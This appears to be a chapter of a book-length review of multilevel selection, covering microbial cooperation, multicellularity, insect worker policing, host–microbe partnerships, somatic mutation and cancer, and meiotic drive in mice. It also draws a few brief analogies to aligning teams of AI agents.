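de Vargas Roditi, Boyle and Xavier (2013), in *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait*, engineered a strain that secreted at a constant rate, and they set that rate to give the largest colonies. Within 24 hours, a colony of these cooperators reached the edge of a nine-centimetre dish, while a colony of defectors stayed less than a centimetre wide. But when the researchers mixed the two, the cooperators' share fell from every starting proportion. Adding cooperators also stopped making colonies much larger once they were more than half the population.

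The researchers entered these results into the Price equation to calculate what would happen across many colonies. Cooperators that began as half of the whole population would increase only if relatedness was above 0.53, and would replace the defectors completely only if it was above 0.84. If chance alone determined which cells founded each colony, reaching that higher level would require an average of 0.65 founding cells per colony, so many colonies would have no founder.

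The natural strain, by contrast, starts secreting only when the bacteria are crowded and have more carbon than they need for growth, so secretion barely slows their growth. In mixed colonies, these regulated cooperators did slightly better than the defectors, and the colonies kept getting larger as the cooperators' share rose. In the calculations, the cooperators increased at every level of relatedness, even when the researchers removed their small advantage within colonies.

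Regulation thus did much of the work that high relatedness had to do for the constant cooperators.

The outcome also depended on the kind of benefit cooperation gave. Swarming gives a colony access to more food, so a cooperative colony still has more cells after growth stops. De Vargas Roditi and colleagues also simulated a form of cooperation that only helps a colony use a fixed supply of food faster. If the colonies competed for long enough, the slower ones caught up, and selection between colonies no longer favored cooperators. Meanwhile, cooperators had become a smaller share of the mixed colonies, so they declined overall regardless of relatedness.

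The measured competitions lasted only a day, and the longer-term results come from calculations, so this was not an evolution experiment like those with mats and yeast. The natural strain also already regulated its cooperation when the study began. The results explain why regulated cooperation can survive among unrelated cells, but they don't show whether the regulation evolved through selection between colonies or because it saved individual cells resources.

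## What stable organisms, colonies and host–microbe partnerships have in common

Laboratory experiments have followed the evolution of bacteria and yeast for decades at most, and none has produced anything like a mouse or a honeybee colony, which took far longer to evolve. To find out what made such bodies and colonies possible, biologists compare species in which cooperation became permanent with species in which it stayed optional, and look for conditions that differ between them.

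These comparisons cover hundreds of millions of years, but nobody controlled the conditions, and related species are not independent evidence. Humans and dogs both grow from a fertilised egg because they inherited this from a common ancestor, so they should not count as two separate cases of it succeeding. A fair comparison must include how many times a trait evolved as well as how many species have it now.

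### Bodies that start from one cell

Fisher, Cornwallis and West (2013), in *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity*, compared 168 species that form groups of cells, from bacteria to dogs. In 149 of them, new cells stay with the cell they came from, so the whole group is a clone. In the other 19, which include the slime moulds, separate cells gather into a group and may be unrelated. Fisher and colleagues inferred relatedness from this difference instead of measuring it, and cells that gather can still be close kin, with a relatedness of 0.98 in some cases.

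The main question was whether a species can complete its life cycle without forming a body. The amoeba *Dictyostelium* can, so its multicellular stage is optional, but a mammal cannot.

| | Clonal groups compared with gathered groups | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Lineages that became permanently many-celled | 9 of 12, against 0 of 5 | Yes |
| Kinds of cell | About 6 times as many | Yes |
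| Chance of having sterile cells | About twice as high | Yes |
| Share of cells that are sterile, if any are | About 3 times as high | No |
| Number of cells in the group | About 100 times as many | No |

More than 30 of the 168 species are green algae related to *Volvox*, which forms hollow balls of cells. To avoid counting their shared history repeatedly, Fisher and colleagues used a statistical model that accounts for the resemblance between close relatives, and attributed to clonality only the differences that this resemblance does not explain. This leaves few independent cases, so even a hundredfold difference in size can fail to be statistically clear.

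The first row of the table already counts lineages instead of species. If the nine permanently many-celled lineages were distributed at random among the 17, all nine would be among the 12 clonal ones about once in 110 tries. This is good evidence that clonality matters, but only five of the lineages form groups by gathering separate cells, and the evidence would be noticeably weaker if even one of those five were permanently many-celled.

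Clonality might also be a result of becoming a permanent body instead of a cause. Fisher and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, letting both traits evolve without assuming which caused the other, and found the same associations. The result doesn't depend on assuming a direction, but a correlation still can't establish which trait caused the other. The experiments that lowered relatedness in amoebae and fungi are better evidence of direction, because cooperation was lost after relatedness was lowered.

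Starting from one cell also gives a group's cells a shared developmental history, which may make it easier for them to coordinate, for example by turning into different cell types at the right times. Fisher and colleagues consider this compatible with the relatedness explanation, because coordination affects which cell types are possible, while relatedness helps explain why selection favours cells that give up reproduction. This seems right, but shared developmental history and high relatedness nearly always occur together, so the survey can't show how much each contributed. A few cyanobacteria are a partial exception, because they start new groups from several cells that are clones of each other.

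A clonal start does not guarantee the transition either, since three of the 12 clonal lineages never made the transition. Fisher told the University of Oxford that for some species, being in a group is useful only during part of the life cycle, and living as a single cell has large advantages the rest of the time.

### Colonies that start from one pair

Most insect colonies can't be clones, because their queens reproduce sexually. But a young female can gain as much by raising siblings as by raising her own offspring if she is, on average, equally related to both.

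Boomsma (2009), in *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality*, points out that a female is as closely related to her siblings, on average, as to her own offspring when her parents mate only with each other for life. Both values are one-half, so relatedness cancels out of Hamilton's rule, and selection favors helping if it adds even slightly more siblings than the offspring she gives up. If her mother mates equally with two males, her average relatedness to siblings falls to 0.375, and she has to raise 1.33 extra siblings for each offspring she gives up. With ten males, she has to raise 1.8.

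A colony can still gain from helpers under those conditions, but a helper may at some point in her life do better by leaving. Fisher and colleagues argue that selection then preserves her ability to leave, and that this can stall the transition. Colonies become permanent only when their members lose the ability to live any other way, as happened to the cells of clonal bodies. A later theoretical analysis, *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* (Davies and Gardner, 2018), supports Boomsma's link between monogamy and sterile workers.

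Honeybee queens mate with about ten males, which seems to contradict the argument. Hughes and colleagues (2008), in *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*, tested whether queens originally mated with several males. They collected data on the mating habits of 267 species of bees, wasps and ants that live in colonies with workers. They then used a family tree of these species to infer which ancestral habits would best explain those seen today.

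Worker castes evolved nine separate times in this group of insects, and Hughes and colleagues had data for eight. In all eight, the ancestral queen most probably mated with only one male. The estimated chance that she mated with more than one was below 0.01% for one small group of wasps and 4.3% for the group that includes paper wasps and hornets. Every lineage whose queens now mate with many males descends from a lineage whose queens mated with only one.

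Queens with more than two effective mates (a measure that allows for some males fathering more offspring than others) occur only in species whose workers have lost the ability to mate and take over as the main breeder. Honeybee workers therefore became permanent helpers before multiple mating lowered their relatedness to one another. By then a worker could no longer leave and found her own colony, so the colony could survive a drop in relatedness that might have prevented it from forming.

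E. O. Wilson, an ant specialist (not David Sloan Wilson), had suggested the reverse. He thought insects first formed colonies because living together benefited them directly, and became close kin only because they stayed in one place. He said in Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee* that Hughes and colleagues had no data on many lineages that never evolved worker castes.

This objection matters because the strength of the evidence depends on how common single mating was among solitary insects. If half of the solitary ancestors mated once, an eight-out-of-eight result would occur by chance only 0.4% of the time. If nine in ten did, it would occur 43% of the time and would be weak evidence about colonies. Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell whether single mating came before the first colonies or evolved alongside them. Wilson's objection applies less to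 their finding about the loss of workers' ability to mate, because that finding comes from comparing species that all have workers.

### Workers that could lay eggs

Even full sisters are not clones, so kinship leaves some conflict inside a colony. In ants, bees and wasps, a worker that lays male eggs is more closely related to her own sons than to any other male in the nest, but if every worker laid eggs, nobody would feed the young.

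Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate where this should settle if no one interferes. A worker who switches from working to laying replaces some of the colony's males with her own sons, but she also takes away her labour, so the colony raises fewer young. Her gain shrinks as more workers lay, and the loss to the colony grows as fewer work. In a large colony with one queen, the two balance when the share of workers that lay is

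(1 − r) / (1 + r)

where r is the relatedness among workers. Full sisters in these insects have a relatedness of 0.75, which gives 14%. Honeybee workers, at 0.3, should lay at a rate of 54%. In fact fewer than one in 1,000 do.

The difference seems to come from policing. In *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared nine wasp species and the honeybee, the only species with all the necessary data. They measured policing by how much less likely a worker's egg was to survive than a queen's, and dissected workers to see whether their ovaries were active. The table shows five of the ten species, with the formula's prediction in the last column.

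| | Relatedness of workers | Effectiveness of policing | Laying workers with a queen | Laying workers without a queen | Predicted without policing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98% | 0.07% | 36% | 54% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1% | 30% | 32% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98% | 3% | 12% | 19% |
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94% | 8% | 8% | 17% |
| Paper wasp *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 41% | 32% | 26% | 14% |

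Fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective (correlation −0.94). Surprisingly, more workers laid eggs where relatedness was higher. But when a colony lost its queen, policing stopped and this relationship reversed, so workers were less likely to lay if they were more closely related. Relatedness therefore does promote restraint among workers, but differences in policing hide its effect in colonies with a queen.

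To account for shared ancestry, Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared branches of the family tree instead of treating each species as a separate case. For two closely related species, they asked whether the one with better policing had fewer laying workers, then did the same for branches further back. Ten species allow nine such comparisons, each covering a different stretch of evolution, and better policing still went with fewer laying workers. If we leave out the unusual paper wasp and rank the other nine species, the correlation is still about −0.88.

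Ten species is a small sample, however, and the effect of losing the queen varied. In three of them, workers with active ovaries were about as common, or more common, when the colony had a queen. The formula also fits the paper wasp badly, perhaps because it assumes a large colony.

The conflict over which female bees become queens provides another check. A female larva would usually do better as a queen than as a worker, and Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate that 56% of honeybee larvae would become queens if they could choose. Only about 0.01% do, because the adults control their food and give most of them too little to develop into queens. In the stingless bee *Melipona*, adults can't control what a larva becomes, because queens and workers are the same size and grow up in identical sealed cells. The formula predicts that 20% of *Melipona* females will become queens, and up to 20% do. The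 colony needs only one or two queens a year, and the workers kill the rest.

The *Melipona* colony survives despite wasting up to a fifth of its female young. High relatedness therefore seems enough to keep a colony going, while coercion makes it much more efficient. *When Resistance Is Useless* (Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks, 2004) describes how coercion also changes those it targets. If nestmates destroy nearly all worker-laid eggs, selection favours workers that never develop active ovaries, and little policing is then needed.

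Coercion also selects for ways to evade it. Ratnieks and Wenseleers describe another stingless bee, *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, in which some larvae in worker-sized cells develop into miniature queens. These make up 86% of the queens raised but only 22% of those that go on to head a colony. Some Asian honeybee workers lay their eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill their mother, who would otherwise eat their eggs.

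### How a body comes to restrain its cells

A body that starts as a clone does not remain one, because its cells mutate as they divide. Michod and his colleagues modelled how selection could produce protection against this, using two genes. One determines whether a cell cooperates or defects, and mutation occasionally turns a cooperator into a defector as the body grows. The other, which they call a conflict modifier, changes how the body develops and therefore how much a defector can gain.

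A modifier might set aside the germ line (the cells that will become eggs or sperm) early in life. Suppose, for illustration, that one division in 1,000 turns a cooperator into a defector. If a body makes eggs from cells that have gone through 40 divisions, 3.9% of the eggs will carry the defect. If it sets the germ line aside after 10 divisions, only 1% will. Defectors that arise elsewhere may still harm the body, but they can't pass the defect to its offspring.

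The modifier can spread because it is passed on in the same eggs as the cooperation it protects. Bodies that carry it produce more cooperative offspring, which do better than the offspring of other bodies. Its drawback is that cells set aside for reproduction do less work. A modifier for policing spreads for a similar reason, but it works by making cells devote some of their effort to reducing the advantage of defectors.

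Michod calls the germ line and cell policing the first true functions of the group. Once they evolve, a group's success is no longer just the average success of its cells. Michod and Roze (2001) argue in *Cooperation and conflict in the evolution of multicellularity* that a new individual can't emerge without such controls, because variation and conflict within it would frustrate its further evolution. On this account, conflict helps create individuals, because selection wouldn't favor ways of controlling defectors if there were none.

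These models show how selection on bodies could produce the conditions that support it, but one of those conditions is present from the start. In the basic version, every group grows from a single cell, so kin selection is built in, as Michod notes. He and Roze also studied groups founded by several cells, to see when selection would favour a single-cell start. He describes the models as aids to understanding, not reconstructions of any real lineage's history.

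### Lotteries and police

Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, treats the germ line and worker policing as examples of a general principle that if the members of a group can't compete with each other, each can succeed only by making the group succeed. Frank considers preventing competition within the group the second great cause of cooperation in the history of life, alongside kinship.

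The clearest example is how animals make eggs and sperm. An animal carries two copies of most chromosomes, and each egg or sperm gets one copy from each pair, with either copy equally likely. Because the odds are equal, a chromosome can't gain at its partner's expense and gains only if the animal has more offspring. This aligns the chromosomes even when they are unrelated. Some chromosomes do bias the odds in their own favor, which shows that selection has to maintain this fairness.

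A lottery needs no police, but many groups have nothing like one. Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, had asked how policing could start in such groups if it costs the individuals who do it. In the simplest version of his model, an individual's fitness is

(1 − c × a) × [ā + (1 − ā) × z/z̄] × [1 − (1 − ā) × z̄]

Here a is the individual's effort at policing, z is how hard it competes with other members, and ā and z̄ are the averages for its group. The first factor is what remains after policing uses up c per unit of effort. The second is the individual's share of the group's resources, and policing makes these shares more equal. The third is how well the group does, which unpoliced competition reduces.

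In a group of ten unrelated individuals, each one's relatedness to the group (r) is one-tenth, because Frank counts an individual as part of its own group. Without policing, selection pushes competition up to 1 − r, or 0.9, and everyone's fitness falls to 0.1. If one member starts to police with an effort of 0.1, the group's success rises from 0.1 to 0.109. Policing reduces the policer's own fitness by 5% (0.5 per unit of effort), so it gets 0.1036, while the other nine each get the full 0.109.

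The policer is worse off than its companions but better off than members of groups with no police, so policing spreads while it is rare. Frank's general condition for this is that relatedness must be below 1 − c, where c is the fitness a policer gives up by policing. With relatedness at 0.9, members already restrain themselves, and policing spreads only if c is below 0.1. Low relatedness therefore favours policing more than high relatedness does, because the group has much more to gain from it.

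The other nine members still benefit from policing without contributing to it, which makes them a second kind of defector. Frank (1996) asked what happens when policing is less of a burden for some individuals than for others. Small differences in resources led to large differences in effort, so the best-off members did most of the policing. The others still avoid policing, but those who do it lose relatively little.

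Punishment is harder to explain when it doesn't help the group immediately. Frank models cooperators that expel selfish members at a disadvantage to themselves and benefit only later, when their group is more cooperative. A cooperator that leaves the expelling to others avoids the disadvantage, but competition between groups limits how far such freeloading can spread. In this model, selection on whole groups therefore directly supports punishment.

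In other cases, policing benefits the individual that does it, even without competition between groups. Ratnieks and Wenseleers note that workers in some species destroy other workers' eggs and lay their own. They also describe how dominant female meerkats attack and temporarily evict pregnant subordinates, who usually lose their litters. Such policing suppresses competition within the group mostly by letting one competitor win.

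### Does selection on colonies explain their police?

On the broad reading of "selection alone", policing seems to be a product of selection. Nobody designed worker bees to eat other workers' eggs, and the behavior makes the colony more efficient. Frank's model also allows policing to begin among unrelated individuals. If selection can produce policing wherever groups need it, it might be enough to align parts that start with little in common.

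But policing can also evolve without improving the group. A honeybee worker benefits genetically from destroying another worker's egg if a son of the queen takes its place and she is more closely related to him. On the scale Frank uses, her relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/2, and her average relatedness to other workers' sons is 1/4 + 1/(2n), where n is the queen's effective number of mates. The second value falls from 0.75 with one mate to 0.3 with ten. Selection therefore favors policing when n is greater than two, even if the colony raises the same number of males with or without it.

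Comparisons across species support this explanation. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that in 48 species, policing by workers was more common where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. In 90 species, workers' sons made up 0.14% of adult males where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% in the other species. An earlier analysis of 50 species found no effect of relatedness on whether queens or workers produced the males. Much of the variation remains unexplained.

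Some species with singly mated queens, such as the European hornet, also have worker policing. Policing may benefit the colony by making egg-layers work harder. Foster and Ratnieks (2001) suggest that conflict over how many males and females to raise can also favour workers that suppress each other's sons. So policing in a beehive may benefit the colony, but we can't infer from this that selection among colonies produced it.

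A second reply is that the low relatedness that favours worker policing in honeybees arose only after workers were committed to the colony. This follows if single mating came before multiple mating in every lineage studied, as Hughes and colleagues found. Ratnieks and Wenseleers found little evidence that parents created the first colonies by forcing their young to help. They argue that if coercion could start colonies, colonies with workers would be more common, since offspring lose nothing by being made to raise full siblings.

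Groups that form when separate cells gather provide similar evidence. Relatedness in these groups can be low, and Frank's model predicts that policing should spread most easily when it is. Yet none of the five such lineages in Fisher and colleagues' survey became permanently multicellular. The model leaves out a great deal, including whether cells can detect defectors and whether they can leave the group.

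I don't think this shows that policing requires kinship. The ten members of Frank's group were unrelated, but their survival depended on the group's output, so a member that policed others got back part of what it gave up. In the cases we can reconstruct, kinship usually provided that shared interest, and policing extended cooperation that already existed. A developer who wants selection to produce policing among her agents would first have to make sure that an agent benefits when its team does.

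### Hosts and their microbes

A cow can't digest grass without the microbes in its gut. Some biologists call a host and its microbes together a holobiont and argue that selection can act on the partnership as a whole. A holobiont is a meta-organism, like a beehive, but its parts belong to different species, so relatedness between host and microbe can't align their interests.

How microbes reach new hosts can help align their interests with those of their hosts. In vertical transmission, a host passes microbes to its own offspring, as aphids do with bacteria that make nutrients missing from their diet. These bacteria leave descendants only if the aphid does. In horizontal transmission, microbes come from the surroundings or from unrelated hosts. A microbe that spreads this way may gain more by multiplying fast and leaving than by keeping its current host healthy.

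Most animals carry many kinds of microbes that arrive by different routes. Even a microbe inherited from the mother competes inside the host with newcomers and with its own mutant descendants, often for thousands of generations before the host breeds. Suppose outsiders replace 1% of the inherited community each day. A host that breeds at ten days old would still have about 90% of what it inherited, while one that breeds after a year would have less than 3%. If the slower-breeding host did well because of the microbes it inherited, it would have almost none of them left to pass on.

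In the model from *The role of multilevel selection in host microbiome evolution* (van Vliet and Doebeli, 2019), selection on partnerships can favour a microbe that reproduces less because it helps its host, but only under strict conditions. Vertical transmission has to outweigh horizontal transmission, so that partnerships stay different for long enough for selection to act on them. The host's generation also has to be short compared with the time that microbes that don't help need to take over inside the host. Models of groups of one species had the same two requirements.

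*The evolution of the host microbiome as an ecosystem on a leash* (Foster, Schluter and colleagues, 2017) offers a different explanation of why microbes are so often useful. In this account, microbes mostly evolve to compete with one another, and hosts evolve to control them, for example through the immune system and the food hosts supply. One microbe among many gains little by spending resources on the host, because all its competitors share the benefit. The host gets the whole benefit of a better community, so selection on hosts alone can favour those that control their microbes.

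Frank models this as domestication. A powerful host can block the behaviour that harms it, or it can stop its microbes from outcompeting one another, so that they gain only when the partnership does. Unlike the first method, the second may bring the host no direct benefit. In that case, it may not spread unless something else favours it, such as competition between groups of related hosts that share microbes.

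In some partnerships, the stronger partner can keep the weaker one cooperating. Soybean plants house bacteria in root nodules and feed them in return for nitrogen. Ratnieks and Wenseleers describe how the plants cut resources to nodules whose bacteria stop supplying it. They also describe the cleaner fish *Labroides dimidiatus*, which eats parasites off larger fish but can cheat by biting off their mucus. The larger fish avoid cleaners they have seen cheating, switch to others, or chase the cheat, which then behaves better. Neither form of control requires the partners to be kin or to reproduce together.

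The case for treating host and microbes as one unit of selection is that many of a host's traits depend on both. A calf with the wrong microbes will starve whatever its genes, so selection can't act on the two separately. The soil experiments also showed that breeders can improve plants by passing on only the microbes from the best pots. A host's genes may also attract a similar microbial community in each generation, so that new partnerships resemble the parents' even though few microbes pass directly from parent to offspring.

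Critics can accept all of this and still deny that the partnership is a unit. Bees and flowers need each other, for example, but they don't reproduce together or form an individual. If the host's genes rebuild the microbial community in each generation, ordinary selection on hosts explains the resemblance, and the microbes' own success does not depend on the host's offspring. In the soil experiments, the breeder passed the microbes from one generation to the next, which often does not happen in nature.

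The critics seem right about most gut communities, though not about every partnership. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) lists the complex cell as one such transition. Two microbes formed that cell, and descendants of one now live inside our cells as mitochondria, which supply energy. Mitochondria normally come only from the mother, so they can't spread to unrelated hosts, and strains from two parents don't compete within the child. Asking how a particular microbe is transmitted makes more sense than deciding whether holobionts in general are individuals.

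Host–microbe partnerships also show that cooperation within a group may not extend to outsiders. A microbe can belong to a flourishing community and still harm its host. Usually, either a shared line of descent or the host's power to withhold something from the microbe prevents this. If people's relationship to a group of AI agents is roughly like a soybean's to its bacteria, people would be relying on their power to withhold something from the agents.

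### The lineages that left no trace

All these surveys include only groups that survived. A clump of cells that fell apart a billion years ago probably left no fossil, and if its descendants went back to living alone, they now look like any other single-celled species. Suppose 1,000 lineages began to form groups, ten became permanent bodies, five remained optional groups, and the rest died out or returned to living alone. A biologist today would find 15 lineages and conclude that two-thirds had completed the transition, when only 1% had.

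The bacterial mats give a rough idea of how many past failures we may be missing. In every generation, most lines failed and were replaced by copies of the survivors, so someone who saw only the final lines would have thought the life cycle much more reliable than it was.

Survivorship is less of a problem for comparisons between types of group. If clonal and gathered groups disappeared equally often, the contrast between nine out of 12 and none out of five would still be informative. But gathered cells may sometimes have formed permanent bodies that soon collapsed. The survey shows that no such bodies exist today, and it can't show whether any evolved and died out.

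The bias is worse when we ask whether a condition is sufficient. Hughes and colleagues found single mating at the origin of every colony they could test, but they included only insects that have colonies. They left out solitary species whose females mate once, which have the right family structure but evolved no worker caste. Without counting those species, we can say that single mating probably helped colonies to evolve, but not how often selection turns such families into colonies.

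## Where cooperation breaks down inside organisms

Selection on whole bodies has not completely aligned their parts, even after hundreds of millions of years. Every animal alive today descends from ancestors whose bodies worked well enough to reproduce, yet cells still form tumours, and some genes still spread by harming the animals that carry them.

### Competition in healthy skin

A body's cells mutate as they divide. If a mutation makes a skin cell divide slightly more often than its neighbours, the cell's descendants, known as a clone, will occupy more and more of the skin. This is within-group selection, with the body as the group. Biologists call a mutation that gives a cell this advantage a driver, because a cancer usually develops when one lineage of cells accumulates several.

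Martincorena, Roshan and colleagues (2015), in *High burden and pervasive positive selection of somatic mutations*, measured how far this competition goes before any tumour appears. They took 234 tiny samples of normal-looking eyelid skin, which surgeons had removed from four people aged 55 to 73 to correct drooping lids. In each sample they sequenced 74 genes linked to cancer, closely enough to detect a mutation present in as few as 1% of the cells.

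To estimate how many mutations were drivers, the researchers compared mutations that change a protein with silent ones, which don't. Silent mutations rarely help a cell, so the researchers could use them to estimate how many protein-changing mutations would reach a detectable number of cells by luck. For example, if 100 are expected by luck and the samples contain 300, selection probably favoured about 200 of them. By this method, 18% to 32% of the skin cells carried a driver.

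Eyelids might have been a special case because they get a lot of sunlight, which causes mutations. *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age* (Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues, 2018) therefore examined the oesophagus of nine organ donors aged 20 to 75. Oesophagus cells had about a tenth as many mutations as sun-exposed skin cells, but selection among them was stronger. Mutations that cut a protein short were 8.6 times as common as expected from the number of silent mutations, which implies that selection had favoured about 88% of them. Mutations in a gene called *NOTCH1* affected 1% to 6% of the tissue in the three donors under 40, and roughly 30% to 80% in five of the six older donors.

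These samples are small, but other groups have found much the same. *A clinically annotated post-mortem approach to study multi-organ somatic mutational clonality* reports *NOTCH1* mutations in about 15% of healthy skin cells, close to the 14% to 21% in the eyelids. Martincorena (2019), in *Somatic mutation and clonal expansions in human tissues*, cites very similar results from the oesophagus in 139 other people.

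The eyelids still worked as skin, so most of these clones had gained space without obviously neglecting their job, and it would be wrong to call a quarter of our skin cells defectors. Some clones may even protect the body. Only about 10% of the matching oesophageal cancers have *NOTCH1* mutations, far fewer than one would expect if these cancers arose at random from the surrounding tissue. Abby, Dentro and colleagues (2023), in *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium*, report that the mutations that help clones spread in the oesophagus also impair tumour growth. Mutations in another gene, *TP53*, show the opposite pattern, occurring in a minority of healthy cells but in over 90% of these cancers. Selection among cells favours whatever spreads, whether it helps or harms the body.

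The body also limits how far the clones spread. In the eyelids, clones with harmless mutations covered 0.15 square millimetres on average, compared with 0.33 for clones with *TP53* drivers. In mice exposed to ultraviolet light, *TP53* clones grow almost exponentially, so something must slow the human ones fairly early. This limit matters because a larger clone has more cells in which the next driver can occur.

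Martincorena and colleagues estimate that the skin cells had 0.27 drivers each on average, compared with 2.7 in a common type of skin cancer. If drivers were scattered among cells at random, about one cell in 370 would have three or more. Each square centimetre of skin would then contain thousands of such cells, and almost none of them would ever become cancers. So to become a cancer, a cell probably needs a particular combination of drivers and must also get past the body's other defences.

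### Do larger animals get more cancer?

A larger body has more cells that could turn cancerous, and a longer life gives them more time to do so. In the 1970s the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, but do not get vastly more cancer. If every cell had the same chance of starting a cancer each year, a human would develop about 30,000 times as many cancers in a lifetime as a mouse. The usual explanation for this puzzle, known as Peto's paradox, is that selection gave large animals better defences against cancer.

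Until recently, researchers had data on too few species to test the pattern well. In *Cancer risk across mammals*, Vincze, Colchero and colleagues (2021) used zoo records to estimate how often adult mammals die of cancer. Their estimates ranged from zero in 47 species to 57% in the kowari, a small marsupial, but body mass explained less than 1% of the variation. *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025) drew on 16,049 examinations of dead animals. Malignant tumours (those that invade other tissue) were more common in larger species, but only after the analysis allowed for the length of pregnancy. Species with long pregnancies tend to be large and to have less cancer, which had hidden the effect of size. The effect was small. The American Association for Cancer Research reports a 2.1% increase in the risk of tumours of any kind for every tenfold increase in body mass.

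Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, went further and rejected the paradox. They found more cancer in larger species. They modelled the number of tumours instead of each species' percentage, which is unreliable when few animals have been examined. But birds and mammals whose ancestors had changed size quickly had less cancer than others of the same size. Butler and colleagues infer that better defences evolved along with larger bodies. They estimate that an Asian elephant has the cancer rate expected of an animal a tenth of its size.

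Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), who led the two earlier surveys, replied to Butler in a letter, *Paradoxical indeed*. They argue that Peto never claimed that size makes no difference to cancer risk. His puzzle was that it makes much less difference than the number of cells predicts, and Butler's results fit this. They also object that Butler's measure of change treats a lineage that shrank quickly the same as one that grew quickly.

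Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, then reanalysed several of the published datasets, with mixed results.

| | Species | What the researchers counted | Effect of a larger body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincze and colleagues | 191 mammals | Deaths from cancer | No clear effect |
| *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* | 292 mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians | Malignant tumours | More, after allowing for pregnancy |
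| Butler and colleagues | 263 from the same classes | Malignant tumours | More |
| Dujon and colleagues | Seven earlier datasets | Both | In mammals, more malignant tumours but fewer cancer deaths |

Dujon and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on the number of animals examined. They shuffled these numbers among the species while keeping each species' cancer rate the same. The link between size and malignant tumours in mammals remained clear in 42 of 50 trials. They conclude that the data can't yet settle whether cancer risk rises with size.

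The surveys disagree about whether the effect of size is slightly positive, zero or slightly negative, but none finds anything like a 30,000-fold difference. A large animal's cells must therefore be much less likely to start a cancer than a small animal's. This is good evidence that selection on whole bodies strengthened the controls on their cells as bodies evolved to be larger, although it does not identify those controls. The evidence comes from captive animals, whose diets and lifespans differ from those of wild animals.

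### Defences and their limits

Some defences act inside the cell. The tumour suppressor gene *TP53* makes a protein that stops a cell with damaged DNA from dividing, or makes the cell kill itself. Elephants have about 20 copies of *TP53*, while humans have one. In rodents heavier than about ten kilograms, most cells switch off an enzyme that rebuilds the ends of chromosomes, so they can divide only a limited number of times.

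Copies of a body cell's genes reach the next generation only through the body's eggs or sperm, so selection can favour cells that kill themselves. A mutation that disables *TP53*, a gene that helps trigger this cell death, removes this control, which helps explain why such mutations are so common in cancers.

Other defences act from outside the cell. Immune cells destroy cells that display abnormal proteins, a form of policing called immune surveillance. Transplant patients who take drugs to suppress their immune systems get several kinds of cancer more often than other people, so this policing must prevent some tumours. It also selects for tumour cells that can hide from it.

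All these defences use resources or have side effects, and selection on the animal maintains them only if they increase its number of descendants. Suppose that 30% of the adults in a species die each year from predators, cold or infection, and that the survivors breed at a steady rate. Only 2.8% of adults live another ten years, so 2.8% of an adult's expected offspring are born after that. Even if cancer would otherwise kill every animal at that point, a perfect defence would increase lifetime reproduction by only about 3%, so selection would remove it if it also reduced fertility by 5%.

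Selection against late cancers is therefore weak well before an animal stops breeding. Once breeding stops, it almost disappears, unless older animals help their relatives. Dujon and colleagues likewise expect selection for cancer suppression to weaken with age. The spread of mutant clones in older people fits this expectation but isn't strong evidence for it, because mutations would accumulate with time anyway. A developer who selects teams of AI agents by their first week of work would have a similar problem with failures that take a month to appear.

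### Cancers that outlive the body

An ordinary cancer dies with its host, so each new cancer has to evolve from scratch. This greatly limits what selection among cells can achieve.

A few cancers have escaped this limit. Living tumour cells pass between dogs during mating and grow in the new host. All these tumours descend from the cells of a single dog that lived thousands of years ago. Tasmanian devils spread facial tumours when they bite each other, and the disease has killed most devils in many areas. Clams, mussels and cockles also have contagious cancers, whose cells probably travel through seawater.

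Such a lineage no longer depends on the survival of the body it came from. It has become a single-celled parasite, and selection can improve its ability to infect new hosts as long as it keeps finding them. Contagious cancers seem to be rare, partly because a new host's immune system usually recognises foreign cells and destroys them. But they show how much of a body's internal alignment depends on its cells being unable to survive by moving to another body.

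### A chromosome that disables its rivals

Conflict also occurs among genes. A meiotic driver is a gene or group of genes that raises its own chance of being passed on through eggs or sperm above the usual 50%. The best-known example is the t haplotype of house mice, a block of genes that makes up about a third of chromosome 17. Several stretches of its DNA are reversed, which keeps the block together when chromosomes exchange pieces.

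A male mouse with one t chromosome and one normal chromosome makes equal numbers of both kinds of sperm. Genes in the t block produce proteins that disrupt the swimming of both kinds, but only the t sperm have an antidote. *Bypassing Mendel's First Law* describes the other sperm as vigorous but unable to make progress. A male carrier therefore passes the t to 90% to 100% of his offspring, according to *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*. Female carriers have no such bias. In the crosses reported in *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, males passed the t to 90% of their offspring and females to 52%.

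The cost appears when both parents carry the t. Depending on the variant, offspring with two copies either die before birth or are sterile. Suppose that two copies are always fatal, that males pass the t to 90% of their offspring, and that females pass it to half. If mating is random, carriers will increase by 40% per generation while they are rare, because they nearly always mate with non-carriers. As they become common, more of them mate with each other, and 45% of the embryos from those matings die. The share of carriers stops rising at

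1 − √(1/d − 1)

where d is the share of offspring to which a male passes the t. With d at 0.9, two-thirds of the mice would be carriers, and a fifth of all embryos in the population would die. Selection within the animal would have made a gene common that greatly reduces the animals' reproduction.

In the wild, however, only between 0% and about 30% of mice carry the t, so something besides the death of embryos must limit its spread. One likely cause is that female mice often mate with several males. The t disables half of a carrier's sperm, so he tends to lose when his sperm compete with another male's. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* links mating with several males to the decline of the t in a wild population.

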